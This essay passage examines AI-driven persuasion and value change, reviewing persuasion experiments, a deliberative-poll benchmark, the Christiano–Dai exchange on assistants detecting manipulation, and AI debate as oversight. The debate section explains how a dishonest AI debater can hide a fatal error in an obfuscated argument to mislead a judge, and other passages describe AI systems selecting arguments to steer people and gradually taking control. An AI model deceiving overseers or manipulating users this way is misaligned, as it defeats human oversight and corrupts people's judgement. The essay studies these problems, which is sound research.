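An earlier and larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes a language model persuasive. It ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. Extra training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced the accuracy of the models' claims.

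The simplest model of soundness and exploitation treated the two as independent. These results suggest that what makes an argument convincing can also make it less sound. Factual accuracy is only one part of soundness, but it is the part researchers can measure.

The 2026 experiments suggest how accuracy gets lost. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent.

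Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the listener's feeling of having learned a lot. A system trained only to convince such listeners therefore gains nothing from checking its facts. It won't necessarily become inaccurate, and some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but the listeners' reactions won't prevent it from becoming inaccurate.

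These are correlations between a small number of averages, and slowing the AI down changed the length, speed and content of its messages at once. The number of claims also can't fully explain persuasiveness. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation. The reported effect of coaching implies that the coached debaters made fewer than five, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI.

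Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular listener. If the third is right, the AI is searching for a convincing argument in front of the listener, who, unlike Mara, at least sees the arguments that fail.

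Mara's persuader also chose his text with her in mind, and findings on whether that helps are mixed. Akbulut and colleagues contrast a 2024 study by Matz and others, in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, with the 2025 experiments, in which tailoring had only small effects. If tailoring does little, the persuader may predict Mara's reactions poorly, and his search then weakens the evidence less. But tailoring a message to a reader's profile is a much weaker method than testing hundreds of arguments on people who resemble that reader.

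### Advice with good reasons, absurd reasons and none

Moral advice is closer to Mara's case than tax policy is. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three British studies in which people judged everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 for it online. People marked what he should do on a 100-point scale. Their answers show how they weigh a promise against money in one case, which depends on their values but doesn't measure them directly.

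The first study had 189 participants. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read advice for the selfish options gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read advice for the generous ones. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the advice moved them about equally whichever source it was attributed to.

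In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, consulted an AI adviser about other problems, and then answered the dilemma again with the adviser's recommendation in front of them. For half of them, the adviser had been useful up to that point. For the others it had talked nonsense. Someone who asked what to do about lazy teammates heard that daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant would help. The final recommendation came from the same set of texts in both groups. The fitted model implies these average changes:

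| Final recommendation | After useful advice | After nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the generous option | 6 points more generous | 11 points more generous |
| Choose the selfish option | 18 points more selfish | 18 points more selfish |

The differences between the two columns aren't statistically significant, so the adviser's record had no detectable effect. Recommendations from the same source also moved people both towards keeping a promise and towards breaking it, so being moved by them is little evidence of what one should do.

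The third study gave 663 people a recommendation to choose the selfish option and varied the reasons for it. One group read sensible reasons, another read only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, and sensible reasons didn't move them significantly further. With absurd reasons, answers moved about 7 points the other way, though Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks badly wrong.

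On the deference account, a reader can go through an argument, find nothing wrong with it, and then change their values because somebody recommended the conclusion. This is awkward for the view that arguments change minds because people assess the reasons in them, which is how rational persuasion is supposed to work. Most defences of Mara's new value assume that she was persuaded in that way.

Participants who had read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but the study did not detect that they had changed their views any more than participants who had read none. Many participants also said that they would have given the same answer whatever the adviser recommended. If people are this poor at telling what changed their minds, the fact that Mara explains her change by repeating the argument is weak evidence that the argument caused it.

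But the third study doesn't show that reasons do nothing. Its reported averages imply that advice with good reasons moved answers by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the recommendation alone. A rough calculation from the published statistics shows that this gap is compatible both with reasons adding nothing and with their doubling the effect. The version without reasons also reminded people that the laptop could fetch $300. The extra $100 is the main reason for breaking the promise, so readers could supply the argument themselves. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the movement may come from being asked again.

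In the political experiments, by contrast, persuaders who provided more information were more persuasive. Perhaps people can think of reasons about an uncle and a laptop on their own, whereas a conversation about policy tells them things they didn't know. In both settings, people seem to screen out little besides obvious nonsense. That is tolerable when most bad arguments are obviously bad. Anyone can see what is wrong with the sentient laptop, but few readers would notice a false premise about what it takes for a copied person to survive.

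Unlike these participants, Mara spent weeks on her argument and raised objections to it. People who think that long probably defer less, but none of the three studies gave participants weeks to think or checked whether the changes lasted beyond the session.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

These experiments measure how far people move, but don't show whether they should have. Anyone who disagreed with the researchers about laptops or taxes would have no reason to accept a verdict based on the researchers' own opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests comparing AI's influence with the changes of opinion in deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups and questions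 experts who disagree with one another. They then answer the same questions again.

Hewitt and colleagues give reasons for treating this as a standard of legitimate influence. People who disagree about which way opinion should move can still agree that this is a fair way for it to change. Participants learn facts and hear from the other side, and when they change their minds, it is mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse.

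The test used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as voting, energy, taxes and the behaviour of chatbots. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models, which acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals and the rest talked about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about American politics and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include ordinary drift.

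Across the proposals, opinion tended to shift in the same direction after the AI conversations as in the polls. The people who talked about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants found some much more compelling and enjoyable than others.

One result that didn't match was the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which narrowed by 0.31 points on average in the polls but stayed about the same in the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

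An invented example shows why such differences matter for the standard. Four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10:

| | Before | After a deliberative poll | After talking to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Carol | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The average rises by half a point in both cases, but the four people's answers move closer together with the poll and further apart with the AI. The benchmark mainly compares averages, so it would score this as a perfect match. A separate measure of spread would show the difference, but it wouldn't detect invented statistics if the AI had used them to lead each of the four to the same answer as the poll.

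Deliberative polls have authority because of how they change minds, but the benchmark compares only the views people end up with. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't show that the same process produced both changes, and they don't want developers to train models to score well on the benchmark. If a deliberative poll had been held on deleting copies and had moved people towards thinking deletion harmless, Mara's friend and her persuader would both have matched its result. The benchmark therefore couldn't have distinguished between them, which was also the problem with using the idealised Mara as a judge.

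A mismatch isn't necessarily a fault either, since an AI might mention a decisive fact that the briefing materials left out. Hewitt and colleagues would therefore have people investigate large differences one at a time, and would worry most about those that benefit the company that made the model. Used this way, the benchmark warns of possible problems, and it is fairly good at detecting a bias that pushes many people the same way.

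A deliberative poll would be less useful in unfamiliar circumstances. Citizens who discuss taxes have paid them, and can compare what the experts say with their own experience. On a question like the deletion of copies, several hundred citizens might all share one weakness, as the ten copies of Tomas might. The poll would still protect them from a persuader who shows them one text out of 1,000, because they would also hear from people who had looked for arguments on the other side.

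### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, people often ask an AI for a moral verdict. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. One of their scales measures what they call value judgment distortion potential, the risk that the AI's view of right and wrong replaces the person's own.

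The scale separates this from legitimate help by who makes the judgement. Suppose a user asks what a good person does when a friend is in an abusive relationship. If the AI asks what matters most to her, and she thinks it through and reaches her own conclusion, the conversation is rated "none", the lowest level. At the "severe" level, the user treats the AI's values as more authoritative than his own. He might ask more than 40 times whether he is a good person, or say that he trusts the AI's judgement above his own on his divorce, his children and his politics.

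Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would mean more than 10,000 severe cases daily. In moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong". The AI often gave one, calling the user's partner toxic or telling the user to leave, and users seldom pushed back. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, so user approval is a poor guide to which conversations carry this risk.

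The scale provides no comparable figure for genuine moral learning. A conversation in which someone reasons her way to a better view is rated "none", the same as one in which the AI had no influence on her values.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for cases in which this risk had become real, with someone adopting a value judgement at odds with their own values. They found none in the week's sample, but they warn against concluding much from this, because their method could detect such a case only if the person expressed something like regret in the same conversation. It would miss anyone who fully endorsed the new values, as the kind woman who became a killer did.

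It would probably miss Mara as well, because she raised objections for weeks and reached her own conclusion, both of which count on this scale as signs of a healthy conversation. Nothing in her exchanges would show that there were 999 other texts.

### What remains unmeasured

None of these studies tracked a change in what people care about for its own sake. To do that, researchers would have to vary the facts to see whether the concern survives, and check again later to see whether it lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* comes nearest, since it reports that changes persisted, but persistence alone doesn't show whether people newly care about something for its own sake or have only kept a new belief about the facts.

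None of the experiments tested an argument that someone had improved over months. The conversations lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and the persuaders composed or generated their messages as they went. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained models to persuade, which comes closer to argument search, but such training makes a model more persuasive in general and doesn't perfect a single text for one conclusion. They suggest that future experiments examine repeated conversations, since the effects might add up. So there are still no measurements to replace the invented figures, such as how often the best of 1,000 arguments for a bad conclusion convinces someone.

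Researchers could use factual questions to test whether searching for persuasive arguments helps true answers more than false ones. They could choose questions that have known answers but are unfamiliar to participants, generate 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 candidate arguments for the true answer and the same number for a false one, and compare how often the most persuasive argument from each set convinces people.

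There are no agreed correct answers about values, but an experiment could still assign opposite conclusions at random, as Landes and colleagues did with the generous and selfish options, and test whether a long search makes both about equally convincing. To learn whether the effect lasts, researchers would have to leave people with a randomly assigned value for a year or more. Explaining the experiment to them immediately afterwards would be kinder, but it might undo the change the researchers wanted to measure.

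## Can a capable assistant tell an honest argument from an optimised one?

Mara couldn't tell from the argument she read that her persuader had 999 others to choose from. An AI assistant as capable as the system that wrote them might notice this and warn her. Paul Christiano wrote a short story in which AI systems gradually take control of the future from humans, and in the comments he and Wei Dai discussed whether this kind of protection would work. Dai wondered why the people in the story didn't go collectively insane first, as nations, parties and individuals aimed AI-powered propaganda at one another. Christiano answered that their own AI systems would protect them.

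Christiano expected that attackers would usually be unable to force a message on people, and compared this to people's protection from bullets. Automated systems would read most messages first and report the sender's intended effect to the recipient. Senders would often have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability, so attackers would still face a penalty if someone discovered the attack late. He thought the problem might prove too hard for civilisation to cope with, but it didn't seem to him especially hard in principle.

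### What an equally capable defender knows

Dai imagined telling his own assistant to talk to Christiano in his name, for a very long time if necessary, so as to maximise the chance that Christiano would adopt some moral theory and spread it to his friends. He asked how Christiano's software would distinguish this from an ordinary conversation about ethics.

Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. This is clearest when the attacker generates many messages and sends the one he expects to work best, as Mara's persuader did. The attacker has to predict a message's effect in order to choose it, and an assistant that predicts equally well will expect the same effect.

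Christiano then described a simple case. *X* is the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation. Nobody can carry out that deliberation, so the person's assistant observes *X′*, the judgement she reaches through ordinary thinking and talking. The assistant acts on *X″*, its best estimate of *X*. An attacker sends a message, *M*, that distorts *X′*, hoping to distort *X″* as well.

Suppose the assistant knows everything the attacker knows, including what he wants and which message he will choose. Call this shared information *I*. Once the person has given her judgement, the assistant's estimate is the expected value of *X* given *I* and *X′*. Before she gives it, the attacker can work out what that estimate will be on average:

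$$E[X'' \mid I] = E\big[\,E[X \mid I, X'] \mid I\,\big] = E[X \mid I]$$

The right-hand side is the assistant's estimate before it sees *M*, so the attacker can't expect *M* to move the estimate in either direction. If the attacker could predict a shift, the assistant could predict it too and would already have allowed for it.

For example, let *X* be how bad it is to delete a copy, on a scale where 0 is harmless and 10 is as bad as killing. The assistant starts with an estimate of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Mara's answers scatter around *X* with the same standard deviation, so the assistant moves halfway towards whatever she says. If she says 2, the estimate falls to 3.5. Suppose both sides know that *M* lowers answers by 3 points on average, but by unpredictable amounts, which raises the variance of her errors from 4 to 12. The assistant adds the 3 points back and moves only a quarter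 of the way towards the corrected answer. If she says 2 after reading *M*, the estimate stays at 5, because the assistant already expected her to say 2. If she says 4, the estimate rises to 5.5.

The attacker has still done some damage because, as Christiano pointed out, a message that moves *X′* predictably also makes *X′* less informative about *X*. This is why the assistant gives Mara's answer less weight. The calculation also protects only the assistant's estimate. Mara would still be convinced, and an assistant that acted on *X″* might refuse to do what she now sincerely asked for. Christiano said that a real assistant's deference to its user would be quite different from treating her judgement as evidence. He also said that nobody has a definition of the ideal process, and the disagreements about idealised selves make it hard to produce one.

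### Remarks that could each have been honest

Dai imagined an attack in which an AI imitates normal human conversation about what people ought to do, but steers it towards one conclusion. In Christiano's more detailed version, the attacker generates a few remarks a person might plausibly make next and sends the one that moves the listener furthest towards that conclusion. An honest friend could have made any of these remarks. Without the selection, the conversation would have led somewhere the listener could endorse, but the selected remarks all favour the same conclusion, so the errors accumulate.

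Christiano thought the assistant would notice this after a few instances. Suppose that half of all honest remarks about deletion favour the view that it is harmless and half oppose it. An attacker who generates three remarks each time, and sends a favourable one if he has one, will send a favourable remark seven times in eight. If nine of the ten remarks Mara hears are favourable, the likelihood ratio for selection over honesty is

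$$\frac{(7/8)^9\,(1/8)}{(1/2)^{10}} \approx 38$$

The assistant can do this calculation only if it knows that honest remarks would divide evenly. But if deletion is harmless, people who think about it honestly might come up with favourable points seven times in eight. An honest friend would then produce nine favourable remarks out of ten exactly as often as the attacker does, and the ratio would be 1. To detect the attack, the assistant has to know how one-sided an honest discussion would be, which is a large part of what Mara wanted to find out.

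Christiano conceded that an assistant as capable as the attacker may not be able to tell whether remarks are surprisingly favourable to a conclusion or whether good reasoning simply leads there. The assistant can tell which of two remarks favours the conclusion more, but it may not be able to tell more than that because it hasn't seen the candidates the attacker discarded. He thought this could happen only if the right conclusion depended on things known to other people but not to the listener or her assistant, or if the assistant had to defer to a process involving other people. Otherwise the assistant could presumably generate plausible remarks of its own and see which way they leaned.

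Those exceptions cover a good deal of moral thinking. One reason to discuss values with other people is that they know things we don't, such as what it is like to be poor or to lose a child. Christiano himself said that ideal deliberation is probably a collective activity.

The assistant could write 1,000 arguments of its own and find that the text Mara received would rank near the top. It could then warn her that the text was likely to convince her whether or not it was sound. It would have to give the same warning in version A, where a friend passed on the same text in good faith. This fits Christiano's preference for looking at a message's effects rather than guessing whether its sender was malicious.

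### Errors that neither side can see

Dai also objected that the attack might rely on a false philosophical claim whose error neither the person nor her assistant could detect. Christiano's ideal remedy for a false claim was to explain the error, but the assistant can't explain an error it hasn't found. Making the assistant as capable as the attacker doesn't help, because the attacker has the easier task. He only has to know what will convince Mara, which he can learn by trying arguments on people like her, and he may not know himself whether the claim is false. The assistant has to know whether it is false, and nobody has a test for that.

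His other objection was about what filters would do to honest people. He imagined that Christiano's assistant might keep a model of what an uncompromised Dai would say, and treat anything at the edges of that model as a sign that somebody had manipulated him. People also change their minds without being manipulated, so the model would have to predict those changes too. If Dai changed his mind in a way the model hadn't predicted, his own assistant might warn him that Christiano's assistant would flag the change as suspicious and could block him, which would give him a reason to keep quiet. Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people thought.

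In 1700, a filter with a good model of a typical Bristol merchant would have passed his letters about the price of sugar and flagged a letter that called the slave trade a crime. His readers would have had less chance to find out that he was right.

Dai feared that such mistakes would be permanent. People would have to discuss the filters to improve them, but they wouldn't be able to tell a colleague who wanted a better model from one trying to corrupt it. Something similar could happen to an AI system's own moral reasoning. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, the blogger Matthew Adelstein discussed how selecting against conclusions that seem weird to people could lock in something mediocre.

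Christiano said that he was imagining a different kind of filter, in which the assistant would identify what was actually bad about a remark. He agreed, though, that in the case Dai had in mind, his proposal would look a lot like Dai's. He preferred to postpone moral deliberation until after the period of rapid technological change. In the meantime, people could tell their assistants not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He was less sure that they would, since they might keep arguing on the internet and ask their assistants not to interfere.

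Mara loses little by postponing, since she can keep both copies of her brother while she waits. Waiting is worse when the existing values are causing harm, as the Bristol merchant's were. Dai also worried that people would ask AI systems to protect their values from drift without being able to tell drift from philosophical progress.

### Setting a second AI against the first

Another check is to have a rival AI look for the flaw. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes a method called debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers to a question and a human judge reads the exchange. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information as the winner. Developers would train the systems to win this game, much as they train programs to play Go. They hope that the best strategy is to tell the truth, because the opponent would expose anything else.

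In its example, two debaters advise someone on where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater is good at predicting which objections will succeed, it has already picked its best one, so the failure of that objection is evidence that the others would have failed too. The judge doesn't have to hear them all. Mara's persuader also sent his best argument, but there was no rival debater who could have attacked its weakest premise in terms she understood.

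Debate may also make a bad judge worse. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate acts as an amplifier, so a judge who corrects her biases when someone points them out would do better with it, while one who welcomes statements that confirm her biases would do worse. If so, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, though the paper calls this model an intuition. Mara may be able enough to judge debates about holidays but not debates about copies.

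*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that, for harder questions, an argument that a person could check step by step may be far too long for an AI to write out. The debaters therefore break the question into smaller ones and follow a single branch until they reach a claim that the judge can check. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges. According to the summary in BlueDot's *Debate Update*, an audio edition of their post, a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for these obfuscated arguments at the time.

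Suppose a dishonest debater divides his case into 100 claims that look equally plausible, and one of them is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, so there must be an error somewhere. But if she can challenge only one claim and has to guess, she has a 1 per cent chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge checks a true claim and sides with the liar. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too.

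Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol that changes who has to find the error. A prover, Alice, breaks her argument into claims, and an estimator, Bob, only assigns each claim a probability. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If her argument contains an error that neither of them can locate, Bob can win by giving her claims low probabilities, because she can't reliably identify any of those probabilities as unreasonable.

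Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest prover with a suitable argument can beat any dishonest estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator using a comparable amount of computation can beat a dishonest prover on average. Three of the researchers later found and corrected an error in an early version of the main theorem.

A suitable argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each has a probability of 0.999, the conclusion has a probability of about 90 per cent, but if each has 0.99, this falls to about 37 per cent. Bob can therefore defeat the argument by being slightly more pessimistic about each claim. But if Alice gives five independent reasons, any one of which would be enough, the conclusion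 has a probability of 99.97 per cent when each reason has a probability of 0.8, and 99.8 per cent when each has 0.7.

Some philosophical arguments are unstable. Someone might argue that deleting a copy one second after making it is harmless, that one more second never makes a difference, and that it is therefore harmless to delete a copy that has lived for a year. That argument takes more than 30 million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol rejects all unstable arguments, even correct ones, because it can't tell which are correct. They regard this as erring on the side of safety. But rejecting an argument for changing a value leaves the old value in place, which is safe only if the old value is no worse than the new one.

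### No answer sheet

A debate has to end in something the judge can decide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a function that answers yes or no to any question and whose answers count as the ground truth. The last question in a debate about software might be which version of a library a program uses, which anyone can look up. But a debate about deletion might end with the question of whether anything of value ends when a copy stops and its memories survive. Debate can reduce a long argument to this one premise, but Mara still has to judge the premise, and the persuader was counting on her judgement of it.

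*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the usual assumption behind such methods. People's true preferences are a function

$$f : \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$$

that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. If Dai is right that values cover only some situations, this function is undefined for some of the questions that people would most like to ask. If Tomas's view depends on which essay he reads first, there is more than one candidate for *f*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) accepts that many tasks are subjective or fuzzy, and concludes that people must verify the results. This is reasonable if people judge such tasks well, but on unfamiliar moral questions that is what is in doubt.

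The experiments on debate have mostly used questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41 to 58 per cent. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with differing prior beliefs judge claims about COVID-19. With debate, they reached 70 per cent accuracy, and AI judges imitating people with similar backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent.

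These results are encouraging for disputed facts, since people often hold factual beliefs as stubbornly as moral ones. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work that compared four methods of overseeing a stronger system. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

Questions about the deletion of copies have no agreed answers, so nobody can calculate the percentage of correct answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that when a question has an agreed answer, researchers can define lying as defending the wrong side. The study used subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer. The models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. Mara might therefore learn from a debate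 what the model already believed, but she would still have to find out whether that belief was right.

### A theory of good philosophical reasoning

Dai's own remedy is to work out what makes philosophical reasoning correct, a subject called metaphilosophy. AI systems could then use a true theory of it to support people's reasoning and correct their mistakes. An assistant with such a theory could tell Mara that a step in an argument was a kind that often leads to false conclusions, even if it didn't know whether deletion was harmless. Dai calls the idea "metaphilosophical paternalism". He thinks the work may take decades, and advocates pausing AI development until people have solved the problem.

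He hopes people will accept the theory as widely as they accept the standards of mathematics and science, so that no authority needs to impose it. He would like it to be even clearer than our present understanding of mathematics, which still contains puzzles such as Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest number that can't be named in fewer than fifteen words" names that number in twelve.

A commenter doubted that people would agree on a metaphilosophy, because many would judge it by whether it invalidated beliefs they already held, and any tactics that could talk them out of this would work equally well for other conclusions. For example, a believer who learns that the theory counts against faith may take this as proof that the theory is wrong. He may be reasonable to do so, since people do test general principles against particular convictions, and the quality of a theory of reasoning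 is no easier to observe than the truth of his faith.

Dai found this outcome quite plausible but not certain. A good theory might attract people even though it invalidated some of their beliefs, or people might accept it before seeing its consequences because working them out would take so much computation. The second possibility hardly seems like agreement, since people would not know what they were accepting. Dai added that the theory could help to decide what to do about people who rejected it, and might even justify imposing it on them or persuading them with tactics that would work for any conclusion. But those people would have no reason to accept that justification unless they already accepted the theory. Its supporters would be using the theory to justify how they spread it, much as the widow used her faith to judge how she had come by it.

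Another commenter shared this worry and added that there may be no good metaphilosophy. Dai agreed that this was possible but thought it would be very strange, because most fields of philosophy would then have no objective or commonly agreed way to determine how good an argument is, even with unlimited time. He noted that many people call morality subjective, but almost nobody thinks the claim "morality is subjective" is itself subjective. If long research found no theory, he hoped it would at least explain why. Someone else argued that if there is no right way to do philosophy, people should decide which ways they endorse before they delegate the work to systems smarter than they are.

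Some purposes may not require a complete theory. If researchers showed only that a certain style of argument convinces readers equally often of opposite conclusions, an assistant could flag that style without taking a position on what philosophy is. This would help Mara against common tricks, though a persuader could search for an argument that avoided every flagged style.

In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, systems could become very persuasive before they are any good at judging the views they persuade people to adopt. The interview also covered whether a good future requires philosophical agreement or only well-designed institutions. Courts are some evidence that institutions could be enough, since they settle disputes among people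 who disagree about the nature of justice.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog (Adelstein's pen name) is more hopeful, though he accepts that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified. His interview discusses training AI systems with different rules for forming beliefs and looking for conclusions they converge on. Agreement among such systems would be better evidence than agreement among the ten copies of Tomas, as long as the different rules led to different mistakes. Systems that had all learned from the same human writing might still share its errors.

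### Rewarding correct arguments and not convincing ones

Michael Dickens, who writes about the risks of AI, worries that even a friendly AI could persuade people of mistaken ethical principles. Having professional philosophers grade an AI's arguments is an obvious way to improve its philosophy, but it trains the AI to write arguments that sound right to philosophers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models to persuade made their claims less accurate. Dickens has also considered having an AI prove its conclusions formally, but this works for only some questions.

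His alternative is to train the AI on human feedback but to penalise it when people approve of something provably wrong. One simple version would score arguments as follows:

| Conclusion | Reader is convinced | Reader is not convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Provably true | +1 | 0 |
| Provably false | −1 | 0 |
| Nobody can prove it either way | No score | No score |

If this worked, being convinced by the AI would again be good evidence that its conclusion was true. For example, if it convinced readers of 60 per cent of the true conclusions it argued for and only 6 per cent of the false ones, the likelihood ratio would be 10.

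The last row has no score because rewarding the AI for convincing readers there would bring back the original problem. The AI would therefore get no direct training on moral questions, and its restraint would have to carry over from questions with proofs. Dickens notes that language models tuned to behave badly in one narrow way start behaving badly in many others, so training on narrow cases can have wide effects. But a model could also learn to hold back only where someone can catch it.

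Dickens says that his method probably wouldn't work and that he can't tell whether it would reduce or increase the risk. To avoid convincing people of falsehoods, a model may have to learn which falsehoods would convince them, and a persuader could use that knowledge. Researchers could test for transfer by training a model on arithmetic and history and then measuring how often it convinces people of false claims in chemistry. A low rate would be a good sign, but weaker evidence about ethics, where the model may not know which of its convincing arguments are wrong.

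## Is it reasonable to reject an argument one cannot refute?

Mara could decline to believe the argument for deletion even if neither she nor her assistant can find a flaw in it. Most people would call that stubborn, though a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke seems to show that anyone who knows something may ignore all evidence against it.

### Evidence one knows to be misleading

Ines walked past the marsh on Sunday, so she knows that it was there. Any evidence that it wasn't is therefore misleading, since it supports something false. She can work this out on Sunday evening, before any such evidence turns up. It also seems sensible to ignore evidence that one knows is misleading. So it seems she may ignore anyone who tells her the marsh had gone by then, along with any evidence against anything else she knows. Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox, because each step looks right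 but the conclusion looks absurd.

Gilbert Harman, who published the puzzle in 1973 and credited Kripke with it, replied that new evidence can take knowledge away. On Tuesday the local newspaper reports that the council drained the marsh last month and that walkers are now seeing a flooded field. Suppose Ines was 99 per cent sure that the marsh was there, and that such a report is 50 times as likely if the marsh has gone as if it hasn't. Her odds fall from 99:1 to about 2:1, or 66 per cent. Even if the marsh was there, she no longer knows that it was, so she no longer knows that the report is misleading and has lost her reason for ignoring it.

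Kripke later answered that he had meant a resolution made in advance. For example, Ines could cancel the newspaper on Sunday evening, while she still knows. Harman's reply explains why she should take the report seriously once she has read it, but not why she should read it.

The problem is that she would make the same resolution just as readily about things she has got wrong. If she thinks she knows 100 things and is right about 97, the resolution protects her from being misled about the 97 but leaves her permanently mistaken about the other three. This is a bad policy if she is reading an honest local newspaper. It looks better if her reading comes from someone who has 1,000 arguments to choose from.

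### What failing to find the flaw shows

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl calls an argument apparently flawless if someone who has heard it finds every step compelling and has at most a vague hunch about what is wrong with it. A trick proof that 1 = 0 can be like this for a pupil who doesn't notice the division by zero, but the pupil still knows that 1 isn't 0. In another of Fantl's examples, a murderer learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon. He can't explain the fingerprints, but he still knows that he committed the murder.

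Fantl argues that the same can be true of disputed questions in ethics, politics and religion. Clever people often produce misleading arguments whose flaws others can't find, so failing to find a flaw in an argument is weak evidence that its conclusion is true. He quotes the philosopher Tom Kelly, who recommends asking what best explains the failure. If the best explanation is one's own limitations, keeping the belief shows a kind of modesty.

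Suppose Mara is 99 per cent sure that some conclusion is false, and would find a clever argument for it flawless 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so finding the argument flawless should lower her confidence to 98 per cent. That drop is small, but Fantl's closed-minded person would not lower their confidence at all. If knowledge does not require certainty, though, Mara can probably still know that the conclusion is false.

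Fantl permits a person to reject an argument she can't refute only if she knows that its conclusion is false, which requires a true belief with good support. The support should also be of a kind she can judge well, while the argument uses methods she can't. Someone who knows nothing about advanced statistics shouldn't be surprised if a misleading statistical argument fools her, so such an argument barely threatens what she knows on other grounds. Fantl therefore thinks that being an amateur can help a person keep her knowledge. *Let Me Think About It More* (Ballantyne 2024) questions this, and Fantl defends it in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*. One reason for doubt is that an inexperienced person is also less likely to have had the knowledge to begin with.

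He then draws the moral conclusion that, in ordinary situations, a person who knows that an argument is misleading shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly, because she would have to be willing to lose confidence in something she knows. He adds that she often shouldn't engage with a closed mind either, since she would have to deceive the other person about whether she is willing to change her mind, or else treat them with disrespect.

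### Knowing that one is gullible

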